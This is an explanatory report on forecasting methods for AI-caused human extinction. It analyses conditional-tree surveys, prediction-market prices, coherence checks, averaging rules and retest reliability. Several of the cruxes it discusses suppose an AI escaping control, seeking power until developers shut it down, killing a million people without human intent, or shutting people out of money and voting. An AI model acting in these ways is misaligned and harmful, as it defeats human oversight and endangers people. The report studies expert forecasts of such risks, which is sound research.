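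The two sets also covered different subjects. Harms caused by AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels in the interview set but only 7% in a collection of 265 platform questions. The popular questions in the comparison included whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI could make a full-length film on request, both of which scored 0.00%.

The researchers point out that it is unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions beat questions people chose for other reasons. Users of forecasting sites may want to predict an election because it matters to them, regardless of what it implies about 2100. The near-term interview questions averaged only about 1.2% of the maximum, so even with a ninefold advantage they leave almost all the uncertainty unresolved.

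A bigger weakness is that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the interviews from that of the filter. Most of the interview questions had already scored well with the same superforecasters or with the experts' stand-ins, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. The two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best popular questions. One-minute ratings of all 265 platform questions might also have turned up some good ones without any interviews.

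The experts' ratings support the main result less strongly. The experts rated 13 questions, only two of which were platform questions. One of those two, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, ranked third.

### All sixteen combinations

For the scenario survey, the researchers sent each superforecaster a spreadsheet listing all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to the four cruxes. Forecasters estimated the probability of each scenario and the probability of U if that scenario happened. The scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%. The spreadsheet showed forecasters their earlier answers on the separate cruxes and calculated the overall probability of U implied by their new answers, so they could check whether it matched their overall estimate.

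Seven of the eight responded. Their averaged answers put the overall risk at 0.94%, well above the earlier 0.25%, mainly because one forecaster had become much more worried. The published results include these scenarios:

| Scenario | Relative risk | Probability of U |
|---|---|---|
| **None of the four cruxes happens** | 0.3 | About 0.3% |
| **Neither the pathogen finding nor the AI deaths** | About 0.5 | About 0.5% |
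| **Both the pathogen finding and the AI deaths** | 6.6 | 6.21% |
| **All four cruxes happen** | 10.7 | About 10% |

The two middle rows average over the other two cruxes. The forecasters gave a 2.82% chance that the pathogen finding and the AI deaths would both happen, and that combination accounts for about 19% of their total risk estimate. The scenario in which no crux comes true contributes at most 30% of the total, even if it is nearly certain to happen, so at least 70% comes from scenarios in which at least one of the four cruxes comes true.

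Multiplying the four relative risks from the main survey gives a more than 1,300-fold increase, which would raise the original 0.25% far above 100%. When the scenario survey asked forecasters about the combination directly, they gave 10.7. This gap is a good reason not to build a combined estimate from separate ones, but it doesn't measure interaction, because the separate figures are averages of individual ratios and a few extreme ratios inflate them.

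### The sign of the interaction

The combination of pathogens and AI deaths comes closest to this report's main question because it joins two routes to catastrophe. The interaction term depends on four risks, of which two are available: 6.21% if both events occur and about 0.47% if neither does. The published text does not include the risks for each event alone.

Total probability limits what the missing figures can be. In the main survey, the pathogen finding had a 39% chance and the AI deaths had 6%. If those figures still held in 2024, the pathogen finding alone had a 36.2% chance, the deaths alone had 3.2%, and neither had 57.8%. The four risks, weighted by these chances, must average 0.94%. The two known risks account for 0.45 points, so the unknown ones must supply the remaining 0.49:

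0.362 × (risk with the pathogen finding alone) + 0.032 × (risk with AI deaths alone) = 0.49%

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation, and they disagree about the interaction:

| Risk with AI deaths alone (supposed) | Risk with the pathogen finding alone (implied) | Additive interaction, in points | Risk with both, if the effects multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | +4.4 | 2.7% |
| 4% | 1.0% | +1.7 | 8.6% |
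| 7% | 0.7% | −1.1 | 11.1% |

The forecasters' figure of 6.21% is above the multiplicative prediction in the first row and below it in the other two. The published text therefore does not determine the sign of the interaction on either the multiplicative or the additive scale. The additive interaction is positive if the risk with AI deaths alone is below about 5.8%, and negative if it is higher.

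In the last row, the pathogen finding lowers the risk from 7% to 6.21% once AI has killed a million people, which seems odd. If we assume that neither event ever lowers the risk, the additive interaction must lie between −0.3 and +4.9 points, so it is either positive or close to zero, but the multiplicative interaction could still have either sign. The additive interaction would also have to be positive if by 2024 the forecasters had raised their probability of the AI deaths from 6% to more than about 10.5%.

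The dependence between the two events is easier to estimate. If they were independent, the probability of both happening would be 2.3%, a little less than the reported 2.82%. On these figures, the probability of the AI deaths is 7.2% with the pathogen finding and 5.2% without it. A modest change in either borrowed probability could remove this difference.

The researchers averaged the scenario probabilities and the risks separately, so, as with the group medians on war, the averages could show an interaction that is absent from every forecaster's own table. The individual answers would be a better place to look for one.

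### What the two cruxes actually say

Short labels such as "extinction-level pathogens" make these events sound more definite than they are. That crux resolves yes if, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of experts think it is possible, or will be within 70 years, to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction. At least 30% must also think it could probably be made for less than $5 million within that time. The condition is therefore an expert opinion about a technology that may not exist until near the end of the century, and it can be met without anyone having built or released such a pathogen.

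It doesn't mention AI either. The link to U comes from the definition of an AI-caused extinction, which includes events that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that could count. Some of the increase in risk may therefore come from misuse of AI to make weapons and some from misaligned systems that use the same technology, and the four-cell table cannot separate the two.

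The AI-deaths crux already combines two events. It requires that AI kill more than a million people without any human in control intending it, and that a panel then find, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident by less than 10%. A forecaster who raises the risk of extinction 23-fold might be reacting to the deaths, the failed response, or both together. The writers kept the part about the response here, though they had dropped it from the question on voting and travel.

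The timing is also a problem, because if AI killed everyone in 2045, no panel would survive to judge the response and the crux would technically resolve no. Extinction would then count towards the risk *without* AI deaths. Forecasters may sensibly have ignored this, but any who followed the wording literally would have put extra risk in the cells where the crux fails.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

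Combined questions like this one were common. Of the 25 interview questions about alignment, ten joined conditions on different themes, eight of them with "and". McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions are combined, because adding independent information to a good question usually makes it at least slightly more valuable.

The value of a combined question is the information it gives about U, which doesn't necessarily rise with the risk. For the invented forecaster, the war question is worth 2.5% of the maximum, the escape question 2.9%, and the two answers together 5.4%. A question on whether *both* happen is worth only 2.2%, even though the two events together are more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects. A question on whether *either* happens is worth 4.4%.

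Joining two conditions with "and" can make a question less useful, because a yes becomes rare and a no doesn't show which of the events failed to happen. It works best when the events are dangerous only in combination. If neither war nor an escape raised the risk alone, one question about both would be as informative as the two separate answers. The experts may have used "and" so often because they think AI is a real danger only when several things go wrong together. The interview may also have encouraged it by pushing them towards the most alarming event they could justify as 10% likely.

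### Labour and missing experts

The study used more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and several rounds of surveys to produce one set of scenario forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this labour a main limitation and expects that one or two questions per interview would usually be more efficient. It also suggests using language models or paid crowds to write and filter the questions.

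*CruxBench* (2026) applies part of this idea. It evaluates cruxes that language models generate for long-range questions by comparing a forecasting platform's probabilities before and after each crux resolves. It uses observed changes in probability instead of stated conditional forecasts, although the data cover only the outcome that occurred. The method scores each crux separately by its effect on U, so making such questions easier to produce would not by itself show how two cruxes combine.

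*We made a map of the Doom Debate*, another 2026 project, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, saves effort by using a tree whose branches at each level are mutually exclusive. Each branch has a probability and a chance of doom if it happens, and the total risk is the sum of the products. The 16 scenarios are also mutually exclusive, but they combine outcomes of the same four cruxes, so a reader with the full results can compare a future in which two events both happen with futures in which only one does. This comparison isn't possible when the branches stand for separate kinds of disaster.

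In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question on Metaculus, along with four of the cruxes and a conditional pair for each. These public forecasts can't be used to check the combined estimate, because each pair covers only one crux and the published list leaves out the pathogen question.

The most important group missing from the scenario survey is the experts. They had been willing to give interviews but were much less enthusiastic about rating questions, and the researchers thought the survey would be too laborious for them. As a result, the study's expert diagram shows three separate cruxes side by side, and only the superforecasters' diagram is a true conditional tree.

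We can't use the superforecasters' ratios to fill in the experts' missing answers. A 6.6-fold increase takes the superforecasters' 0.94% to 6.21%, but it would take the experts' 16.8% to 111%. Any interaction the experts see must therefore be different, at least on the ratio scale. The two groups may also disagree about the direction of the separate effects. The five experts who rated the pathogen crux lowered their probability of extinction from AI by a fifth, on average, when they assumed it had come true.

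## Checking answers for coherence and averaging them

A set of answers is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Researchers can test this without waiting for any question to resolve. Some errors are obvious, such as a forecast of 111%, but most contradictions in conditional forecasts are harder to spot because each number looks reasonable by itself and the conflict appears only when someone compares several.

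### Three checks on one person's answers

The simplest check compares a forecaster's two conditional forecasts with their unconditional one. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 4% chance if there is a war and 2% if there isn't can't coherently give it 5% overall, because the overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the chance of war. If the forecaster also gives a probability for war, the check becomes exact. With a 20% chance of war, the overall figure must be 2.4%. An answer of 3.5% lies between 2% and 4%, but it would require a 75% chance of war.

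A joint probability has to fit the two marginal ones:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The probability that two events both happen also can't be negative. Forecasts for each event can narrow its range further, as with two of the public Metaculus questions based on the conditional-tree study. *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) stood at 40% in September 2025, and a question on whether developers will, by 2050, shut down an AI for seeking power stood at 70% in October 2024. A forecaster who accepts both figures must put the probability that both events happen between 10% and 40%. If the events were independent, it would be 28%.

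The coherence check is even less useful for measuring dependence when events are rare. With a 20% chance of war and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, any joint probability from 0% to 5% passes. A forecaster who answers 0% believes the two can't both happen, while one who answers 5% believes the catastrophe requires a war.

The third check is that the probabilities of all the scenarios add up to 100%, which the spreadsheet for the sixteen-scenario survey enforced. In a table that passes, the marginal and joint probabilities can't conflict, because each is a sum of rows. The chance of a power-seeking shutdown, for example, is the sum of the eight scenarios that include one. But someone who wrote 6.25% in all sixteen rows would also pass, while implying that every crux has a 50% chance and is independent of the others. The table can also contradict the forecaster's earlier answers about each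 crux separately, so McCaslin and colleagues let forecasters revise those answers after filling in the scenarios.

### What the automatic check missed

In the study's main survey, forecasters gave three numbers for each crux, and the software tested whether

P(U) > P(U given c) × P(c)

The product on the right is the probability that the crux happens and extinction follows, which can't exceed the probability of extinction. If someone gave a 1% probability for extinction, 30% for the crux, and 5% for extinction given the crux, the product would be 1.5%, and the software would prompt them to revise their answers. It did this only once per question, and the researchers followed up on any answers that were still incoherent at the end.

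The test misses the opposite error, an overall risk too high to fit the other two answers. Suppose someone gives extinction 90%, the crux 50%, and extinction given the crux 70%. The product of the last two is 35%, which is below 90%, so the answers pass. But an overall risk of 90% would require the risk without the crux to be 110%. A complete check would also require that P(not U) be at least P(not U given c) × P(c).

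The test also cannot find a conflict with an answer that forecasters never gave. The survey calculated the risk of extinction without the crux instead of asking for it. A forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 1%, the crux at 50%, and extinction given the crux at 1.9% passes the test, and the calculation puts the risk without the crux at 0.1%. If asked, the same forecaster might have said 0.8%, which would conflict with the other three answers.

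The software also missed contradictions between cruxes, because it checked one crux at a time. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1% and gives each of two cruxes a 30% chance of happening and a 3% risk of extinction if it does. Each product is 0.9%, which is below 1%, so both sets of answers pass. But the products add up to 1.8%, so the forecaster's answers imply at least a 0.8% chance that both cruxes and extinction happen. If the forecaster thinks the two cruxes can't both happen, the answers are incoherent.

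As written, the test also rejects the coherent opinion that extinction is impossible without the crux, because that opinion makes the two sides equal and the formula requires the left side to be larger.

### Testing the Manifold pairs

McCaslin and colleagues' questions also went onto Manifold. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human…* listed prices for extinction under both answers to several cruxes. The cruxes have markets of their own. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, about AI shutting many people out of money, voting, travel or housing, stood at 34% in December 2025. Manifold's market on deep-learning revenue stood at 25% in April 2025, and its market on a power-seeking shutdown at 66% in May 2025. Each row of the table gives a separate route to the overall probability of extinction:

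| Crux | Extinction if yes | Extinction if no | Chance of yes | Implied overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI shuts many people out by 2030** | 34% | 8% | 34% | 17% |
| **Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030** | 13% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
| **Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050** | 45% | 13% | 66% | 34% |

All three rows should give the same answer. The prices come from different months, but that can't explain the mismatch. The overall risk can be at most 13% under the revenue pair and at least 13% under the shutdown pair. Only 13% satisfies both, and only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and a shutdown is impossible.

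Using Metaculus's forecasts for the cruxes doesn't help. Metaculus gave the first crux only 7.9% in January 2025, and its forecasts for the other two were 40% and 70%. With these forecasts, the implied risks become 10%, 8% and 35%.

Both prices in the fourth pair, 66% and 4%, are conditional on an AI catastrophe. The 66% applies if the response to it is insufficient, and the 4% if the response is sufficient. Neither covers a future without such a catastrophe, so the overall risk doesn't have to lie between them.

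These contradictions may be weak evidence of what anyone believes. The conditional market seems to have had only two traders, and anyone who corrected its prices might have to wait until 2100 for a reward in play money. Still, a reader who estimated the risk of extinction from one pair on the page could get an answer five times as high as from another pair.

### Replacing answers with the nearest coherent ones

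The best remedy is to show forecasters the contradiction and let them decide which number to change. When that isn't possible, a researcher can adjust the numbers mathematically. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a list of probabilities coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. They measure a list's incoherence by its distance from the nearest coherent list. If someone gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, the nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 65% and 35%.

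The same method can repair the answers of Molly's expert, who began with 10% for U but whose conditional answers implied 13%. It works on the probabilities of events, so the conditional answers first have to become joint ones. The expert gave O a 25% chance, which doesn't need to change:

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 10% | 11% |
| **U and O** | 6.25% | 5.25% |
| **U without O** | 6.75% | 5.75% |
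| **U given O** | 25% | 21% |
| **U given not O** | 9% | 7.7% |

The two joint probabilities originally added up to 3 points more than U, and the repair closes that gap by moving each of the top three numbers by 1 point.

A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which Hess and Levine cite, gives a good reason for doing this. It concerns proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Each such rule has a matching distance, and a list repaired using that distance scores better than the original whatever happens. With squared errors, the expert's total penalty on the top three rows falls by 0.0003 whether U happens with O, happens without O, or doesn't happen.

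That improvement is certain, but it is tiny beside a total penalty of about 1.7 if U happens. It also applies only to the list as a whole. If U doesn't happen, the repaired forecast of 11% for U scores worse than the original 10%, though gains in the other two rows more than offset this. If the best estimate of U given current knowledge were 1%, the repair would have moved the expert's most important number further from it. Checking for coherence won't reveal that kind of error, since someone who answers 90% to every question about extinction, whatever the condition, is coherent.

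The repaired answer also depends on how one measures distance. With the distance that matches a logarithmic score, the expert's U becomes 11.4% instead of 11%. The choice matters more when the conflicting numbers are far apart. If two people give the same event probabilities of 0.1% and 10%, the logarithmic distance produces the geometric mean of their odds, or about 1%. Reversing the roles of the original and repaired numbers in the formula produces the ordinary average, about 5%.

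Hess and Levine's justification for the reversed version is not a reason to prefer the ordinary average here, because it assumes that each expert has watched a number of independent trials and reports how often the event occurred. No one has watched any trials of an AI catastrophe. When the assumption holds, the reversed version gives the most likely values for the true probabilities, with more weight for experts who saw more trials.

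Researchers could also give more weight to forecasters whose original answers were more coherent. Predd and colleagues' theorem doesn't support this, because it compares one person's list with a repaired version of the same list, not with somebody else's. Coherent people might be better forecasters, since care helps with both coherence and accuracy, but this is an empirical claim that researchers can test only on questions that resolve soon. The weights would also have varied little between forecasters in the tree study's main survey, because the software and the researchers had already made people revise the answers that failed the check.

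### How an average creates dependence

Even when every forecaster is coherent, averaging their forecasts can imply a relationship between events that none of them believes in. Suppose one forecaster gives events A and B a 90% chance each, another gives each 10%, and both think the events are independent. They put the chance of both events happening at 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The average chance of each event is 50%, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. The averages instead imply that A has an 82% chance if B happens and an 18% chance if it doesn't.

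The extra 16 points come from the disagreement between the two forecasters. If B happens, the forecaster who gave it 90% looks more credible, and that forecaster also expects A. Someone who doesn't know which forecaster to trust should therefore raise their estimate of A after seeing B. But both forecasters think preventing B would have no effect on A, so the 82% may be a reasonable prediction but is no help in deciding what to prevent.

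This is likely to happen with AI risk, because people who worry about one danger tend to worry about others. In an example with figures close to those from the 2023 project on sceptics and worried participants, a sceptic gives a long declared war a 2% chance and an AI catastrophe 0.1%, while a worried forecaster gives them 11.5% and 20%. Both think the two events are unrelated. Averaging their joint probabilities gives the catastrophe a 17% chance with a war and 9.5% without one, so war appears to nearly double the risk even though neither forecaster thinks it has any effect.

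Averaging can create an interaction in the same way. Suppose a pessimist gives A and B 20% each and extinction 10%, whatever happens with A and B. An optimist gives A and B 2% each and extinction 0.1%, again whatever happens. Both treat A and B as independent. Averaging their full sets of joint probabilities gives these risks of extinction:

| | No B | B |
|---|---|---|
| **No A** | 4.1% | 8.9% |
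| **A** | 8.9% | 9.9% |

The additive interaction term is −3.9 points because the first dangerous event shifts most of the weight to the pessimist, leaving little for the second to shift.

A researcher can avoid this by averaging each cell separately. Every cell would then be 5.05%, with no effects and no interaction. On the additive scale, this method always gives the average of the forecasters' own interaction terms. On the ratio scale, it can still produce an interaction that appears in neither forecaster's answers. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 1% risk. One thinks A raises it to 10% and B makes no difference, and the other thinks the reverse, so both give 10% if A and B happen together. Neither forecaster's answers contain an interaction on either scale. The averaged risks are 1% with neither event, 5.5% with either alone and 10% with both, whereas multiplying the two averaged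 effects would give about 30% with both. The averages therefore show a strong negative interaction on the ratio scale, which comes entirely from disagreement about which event matters.

The superforecasters in the tree study disagreed in a similar way. For every crux, at least one respondent learned little or nothing from it, though a different crux might still alarm that person.

### What separate averaging does to the total

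Because McCaslin and colleagues averaged the scenario probabilities and the risks separately, the group's total can differ from the average of its members' totals. Suppose one person gives a scenario a 0.5% chance and a 10% risk of extinction if it happens, while another gives it a 20% chance and a 0.1% risk. The scenario adds 0.05 percentage points to the first person's total and 0.02 to the second's, an average of 0.035. Multiplying the average probability by the average risk gives 0.52 points, about fifteen times as much.

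Something similar may have inflated the published total of 0.94%. In July 2023, the eight superforecasters' estimates averaged 0.25%, so they added up to about 2 points. By the time of the scenario survey, one of the seven respondents had raised their estimate from 1% to 4.2%, another had raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. The average of the seven was therefore at most about 0.8%. The remaining 0.14 points must come from separate averaging, or from forecasters whose scenario answers didn't match their stated totals.

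### One forecaster out of eight

The tree study's most striking ratios come from another averaging rule, which averages the factors by which individual forecasters changed their estimates. Eight superforecasters estimated how the risk of extinction would change if AI shut many people out of money, voting, travel or housing by 2030, and their average factor was 13.4. One of them had given the event a 0.5% chance and raised the risk from 0.1% to 10%, a 100-fold increase. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18%, and their average factor was about 1. Three of those seven didn't change their estimate of the risk, and one lowered it.

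Other ways of averaging would have given very different results. The table assumes that the other seven all held their group's average views, with an 18% chance of the event and an unchanged 0.27% risk of extinction:

| Method | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| **Average the eight ratios (the study's method)** | 13.4 |
| **Average the risks given the event, then divide by the average overall risk** | 6.0 |
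| **Average the joint probabilities, then calculate the ratio** | 1.2 |
| **Take the median ratio** | 1.0 |

In the third row, the outlier has almost no influence because they thought the event very unlikely. If it happened, the people who had expected it would have been the better forecasters, and they thought it would make little difference. The same shift of weight creates false dependence in the earlier examples. In the second row, the outlier's view of what would follow counts equally, however unlikely they thought the event was.

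The software checked each person's answers for coherence, but the published average fails the same check. The baseline, which is the total risk of extinction, was 0.25%. Multiplying it by the event's 16% chance and the average ratio of 13.4 gives 0.54%, more than double the total risk. The crux about AI killing over a million people also fails. Its chance was 6% and its average ratio was 23.2, and their product is above 1, so it would fail with any baseline.

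McCaslin and colleagues considered whether the 100-fold answer was a typing error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that it was probably genuine. They also defend averages that an extreme answer can dominate, because one unusual person in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That possibility is a fair reason to keep the answer, but it does little to support calling the average the group's view, since one person in eight can't show how large the faction is.

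The choice also affects which questions look informative. The outlier's answers give the crux 25% of the maximum value of information. Without that person, the crux's average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, below the published scores of four other near-term questions. The researchers also ranked the questions after adjusting for each person's tendency to give high or low scores, and the question about extinction-level pathogens came first among those for 2030.

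Medians resist outliers, but they can hide a minority whose forecasts are very different from the rest. On Metaculus, lbiii (2024) posted the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* In January 2025, 44 people had answered it, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. The site displayed the median as the community's prediction, which was 2% by October 2025, when there were 76 forecasters. A reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that some people had given far higher ones.

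When the median probability is taken separately for each scenario, the medians may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people consider three scenarios, exactly one of which must happen, and each person gives a different scenario 90% and the other two 5% each. The median for every scenario is 5%, so the medians add up to 15%.

### Why four disasters scored lower than one

The AI-deaths crux had a relative risk of 23.2 by itself, but the scenario that combined it with three other alarming events had a relative risk of only 10.7, the highest of the sixteen scenarios in the published results. The risk given AI deaths is an average over the eight scenarios that include them, so it can't exceed the risk in the worst of those eight. A coherent forecaster who also ranked the four-event scenario highest therefore couldn't give both numbers.

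The 23.2 is an average of seven people's ratios, while the 10.7 is the average risk in the scenario divided by the group's total of 0.94%. In an average of ratios, someone whose estimate rises from 0.1% to 10% counts ten times as much as someone whose estimate rises from 4.2% to 42%, even though the second person's estimate rises by nearly four times as many percentage points. Averaging the risks first gives the second person more influence.

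Seven superforecasters answered each survey, though not necessarily the same seven, and opinions had also changed. By the scenario survey, the forecaster at 4.2%, up from 1%, accounted for about three quarters of the sum of the group's estimates. That person could raise their estimate at most 24-fold before reaching 100%, compared with 100-fold from 1%. The higher starting estimate therefore limited the ratio the group could produce.

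The paradox disappears when the risks are expressed in percentage points. The 10.7 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, while multiplying 23.2 by the earlier baseline gives about 6%. That 6% isn't the forecasters' actual average either, for the same reason that the 13.4 was misleading. The drop from 23.2 to 10.7 therefore isn't evidence that the other three events make AI deaths less dangerous.

A researcher could look for an interaction between two cruxes by calculating the interaction term separately for each of the seven completed spreadsheets, on a stated scale, and reporting all seven results. If six were near zero and one were large, readers would see that the forecasters disagreed, whereas an average would show only a moderate interaction.

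## Whether the same people give the same answers again

Seven people each filled in the spreadsheet once. If they would have entered quite different numbers two months later, interaction terms calculated from their answers would reveal little about their opinions. Nobody appears to have repeated the sixteen-scenario survey, but the superforecasters rated 13 of the separate questions twice.

### One minute, then twenty

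The first ratings were the quick ones that McCaslin and colleagues used to filter their 75 questions, at about a minute each. Roughly two months later, in the main survey and its follow-up, the same people spent about 20 minutes on each question. One person's early answers are missing, which leaves seven people to compare. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first round predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help at all:

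| Correlation between rounds | Questions for 2030 | Questions for 2050–2070 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of information (share of maximum)** | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| **Chance of the crux** | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| **Risk of extinction given the crux** | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The correlation of 0.03 has a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.31. The standard formula for that interval assumes 49 independent pairs of scores, but the seven people supplied seven pairs each, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

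The same people are unlikely to be almost perfectly consistent about 2050 and almost random about 2030. Much of the contrast probably comes from how heavily a correlation weights extreme answers. Among the later questions, the one about AI killing over a million people had the highest average score in both rounds (6.82% and then 6.34%), while the other five all averaged below 2%. A single respondent caused the high average each time, and that person's own score must have been around 40%.

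An invented example shows how much one such person can raise the correlation. Suppose 41 of the 42 pairs of scores for the later questions are random noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the last pair is 40 points above the rest in both rounds. The correlation would be 0.97. In the real data, the correlations for the four later questions with low average scores were only between 0.1 and 0.4. The same respondent may also account for much of the 0.92, if they gave a very high risk of extinction after the AI deaths in both rounds.

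One person could also have produced the low correlation for 2030. The respondent who gave 25% of the maximum to the question about AI shutting people out of money, voting, travel or housing had given it 1.8% in the quick round. The same respondent gave the question about extinction-level pathogens 43% in the quick round and 1.2% later. Even if the other 47 pairs of scores had been identical in both rounds, with an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, these two reversals would have reduced the correlation to 0.08.

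Each person's own correlation is more informative. On the questions for 2030, two of the seven people had correlations above 0.8, and the other five were near zero or slightly negative. On the later questions, five people had correlations of at least 0.9, and the other two had 0.33 and −0.37. So the near-term answers were unstable for most people, not just for the outlier, and the later answers were more stable for most. But each correlation is based on only six or seven questions, so a single question that alarms someone in both rounds is enough to give them a high correlation.

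### What changed between the rounds

The task changed between rounds, so this wasn't a proper test of stability. In the first round, the pathogen question described a virus that spread faster than "[X]" and killed a larger share of the infected than "[Y]", with placeholders where the numbers should have been. The missing numbers may explain why the outlier's score for that question fell so sharply, but they can't explain why the same person's score for the question about AI shutting people out rose fourteenfold, because the wording of that question stayed the same.

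The extra thinking time probably mattered too. In the quick round, everyone gave a score of zero to the question about whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years, but in the main survey it ranked second among the questions for 2030. A minute may not be long enough to work out how company revenue is connected to human extinction. The median probability people gave to the cruxes also rose, from 12% to 23% for the 2030 questions and from 10% to 25% for the later ones.

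Random variation wouldn't move most answers in the same direction, so part of the difference between rounds presumably comes from thinking longer. The low correlations are therefore good evidence against relying on one-minute forecasts, but weaker evidence against relying on 20-minute forecasts, which might agree much better with a second 20-minute attempt.

### Opinions that drift

The superforecasters' average probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in the scenario survey, which ran in February and March 2024 with a follow-up in May. Part of the rise came from two of the seven respondents, who had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues think that news in the intervening months, or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios, may have changed the respondents' minds.

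The second explanation is more troubling for anyone measuring an interaction, because it means the measurement changes the forecaster's opinion. A forecaster who first put the overall risk at 0.1% but felt uncomfortable entering less than 0.2% for any of the sixteen scenarios would finish with an overall estimate of at least 0.2%.

Five people didn't change their estimates, but this is not strong evidence of stability, because each person's spreadsheet showed their earlier answers. They may have held the same opinion for seven months, or they may have seen the old number and left it alone.

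A much larger panel has since answered one question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which forecast in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI will be by 2040. The answers use a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists spread their probability over the levels, and the institute calculated each person's expected level:

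| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| **Superforecasters** | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| **Public** | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts changed more than these averages did. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels, at least twice the average change in either group.

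AI advanced a great deal in those nine months, so a sensible panel's answers should have drifted upward somewhat. It is harder to explain why more than a tenth of the panel moved down a full level. Some may have read the same news differently, and others may have forgotten their earlier answer and given a different one. A third round soon after the second, with little news in between, would help distinguish these explanations.

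The panel is large enough to detect the average change even though individual answers moved so much. With 264 people and a standard deviation of 0.9 levels, the standard error of the average change is under 0.06 levels. With seven people it would be 0.34, nearly as large as the shift among the superforecasters. The repeated question was unconditional, so we can't tell from these results whether people's views of how one event affects another change as much as their general expectations of AI.

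### How errors add up in an interaction

An interaction term is less reliable than the four risks that go into it. Suppose each risk has an independent error with standard error *s*. The squares of the errors add, whether the risks themselves are added or subtracted:

Standard error of the interaction = √(*s*² + *s*² + *s*² + *s*²) = 2*s*

If the estimates of each risk have independent errors and the same standard error *s*, the effect of one event alone, which is the difference between two risks, has a standard error of about 1.4*s*. An interaction is the difference between two such effects, so its standard error is 2*s*, and a study needs four times as many respondents to measure it as precisely as a single risk.

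Errors within one person's table are unlikely to be independent. Someone in a gloomy mood may raise all four risk estimates by a similar amount, and that shared error cancels out of the interaction, but an error from misreading one row doesn't. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the standard error becomes 2*s*√(1 − *r*), which falls to *s* when *r* is 0.75.

It is also unrealistic to assume equal errors when the risks differ in size. The invented forecaster gave extinction a 1% chance with neither war nor an escape, 3% with war, 4% with an escape and 10% with both. If each figure has an independent standard error of half its value, the interaction of +4 points has a standard error of 5.6 points. Most of that error comes from the 10% figure for both events, the case forecasters have probably thought about least.

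The doubling also applies to ratios, but on a logarithmic scale. The invented forecaster's joint risk is 0.83 times what multiplication predicts. If each of the four risks could easily be off by a factor of two, that ratio could easily be off by a factor of four. It could then be anywhere from 0.21 to 3.3, so the forecaster might believe in a strong negative interaction or a strong positive one.

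Ratios are more reliable when forecasters' opinions drift, for the same reason that they suit comparisons between forecasters with different baselines. If the invented forecaster quadruples every risk estimate, the additive interaction rises from 4 points to 16, while the ratio stays at 0.83.

General worry can also make answers look more repeatable than the effects calculated from them. Suppose two conditional risks each have a retest correlation of 0.92, the figure for the later questions. People who give a high answer to one tend to give a high answer to the other, so suppose the two risks correlate at 0.85 across people, with the same spread. The retest correlation of the difference between them is then:

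(0.92 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85) = 0.47

Most of the consistency in the separate answers came from stable variation in how worried people are, and subtracting one answer from another removes it. An interaction is the difference between two of these subtracted results, so its retest correlation could easily be lower still.

### What seven people could detect

Even if everyone gave the same answers every time, another seven superforecasters would give a different average. The standard error from the choice of forecasters is the standard deviation of the individual interaction terms divided by √7, or 0.38 times the standard deviation. The true average interaction would have to be about 1.3 times the standard deviation to have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test.

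The published text doesn't give the individual interaction terms for the pathogen finding and the AI deaths, so any figure for their spread is a guess. If the standard deviation were 4 percentage points, a study of seven people could reliably detect an average interaction only if it were just over 5 points or larger. That is slightly more than 4.9 points, the largest average interaction consistent with the published averages if neither event ever lowers the risk. Detecting an interaction of 2 points would take about 34 people, and 1 point about 128.

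One person's extreme answer can never make the average pass this test on its own. If six people have interaction terms of zero and the seventh has any nonzero term, the average is exactly one standard error from zero, and it would have to be 2.4 standard errors away to pass. Making the outlier more extreme increases the average and the standard error in the same proportion.

A researcher could protect against outliers by counting only the signs and ignoring the sizes. Seven people with no real tendency either way would all agree on the sign by chance 1.6% of the time, so unanimity would be significant. Six out of seven would not be, because a split at least that lopsided happens by chance 12.5% of the time.

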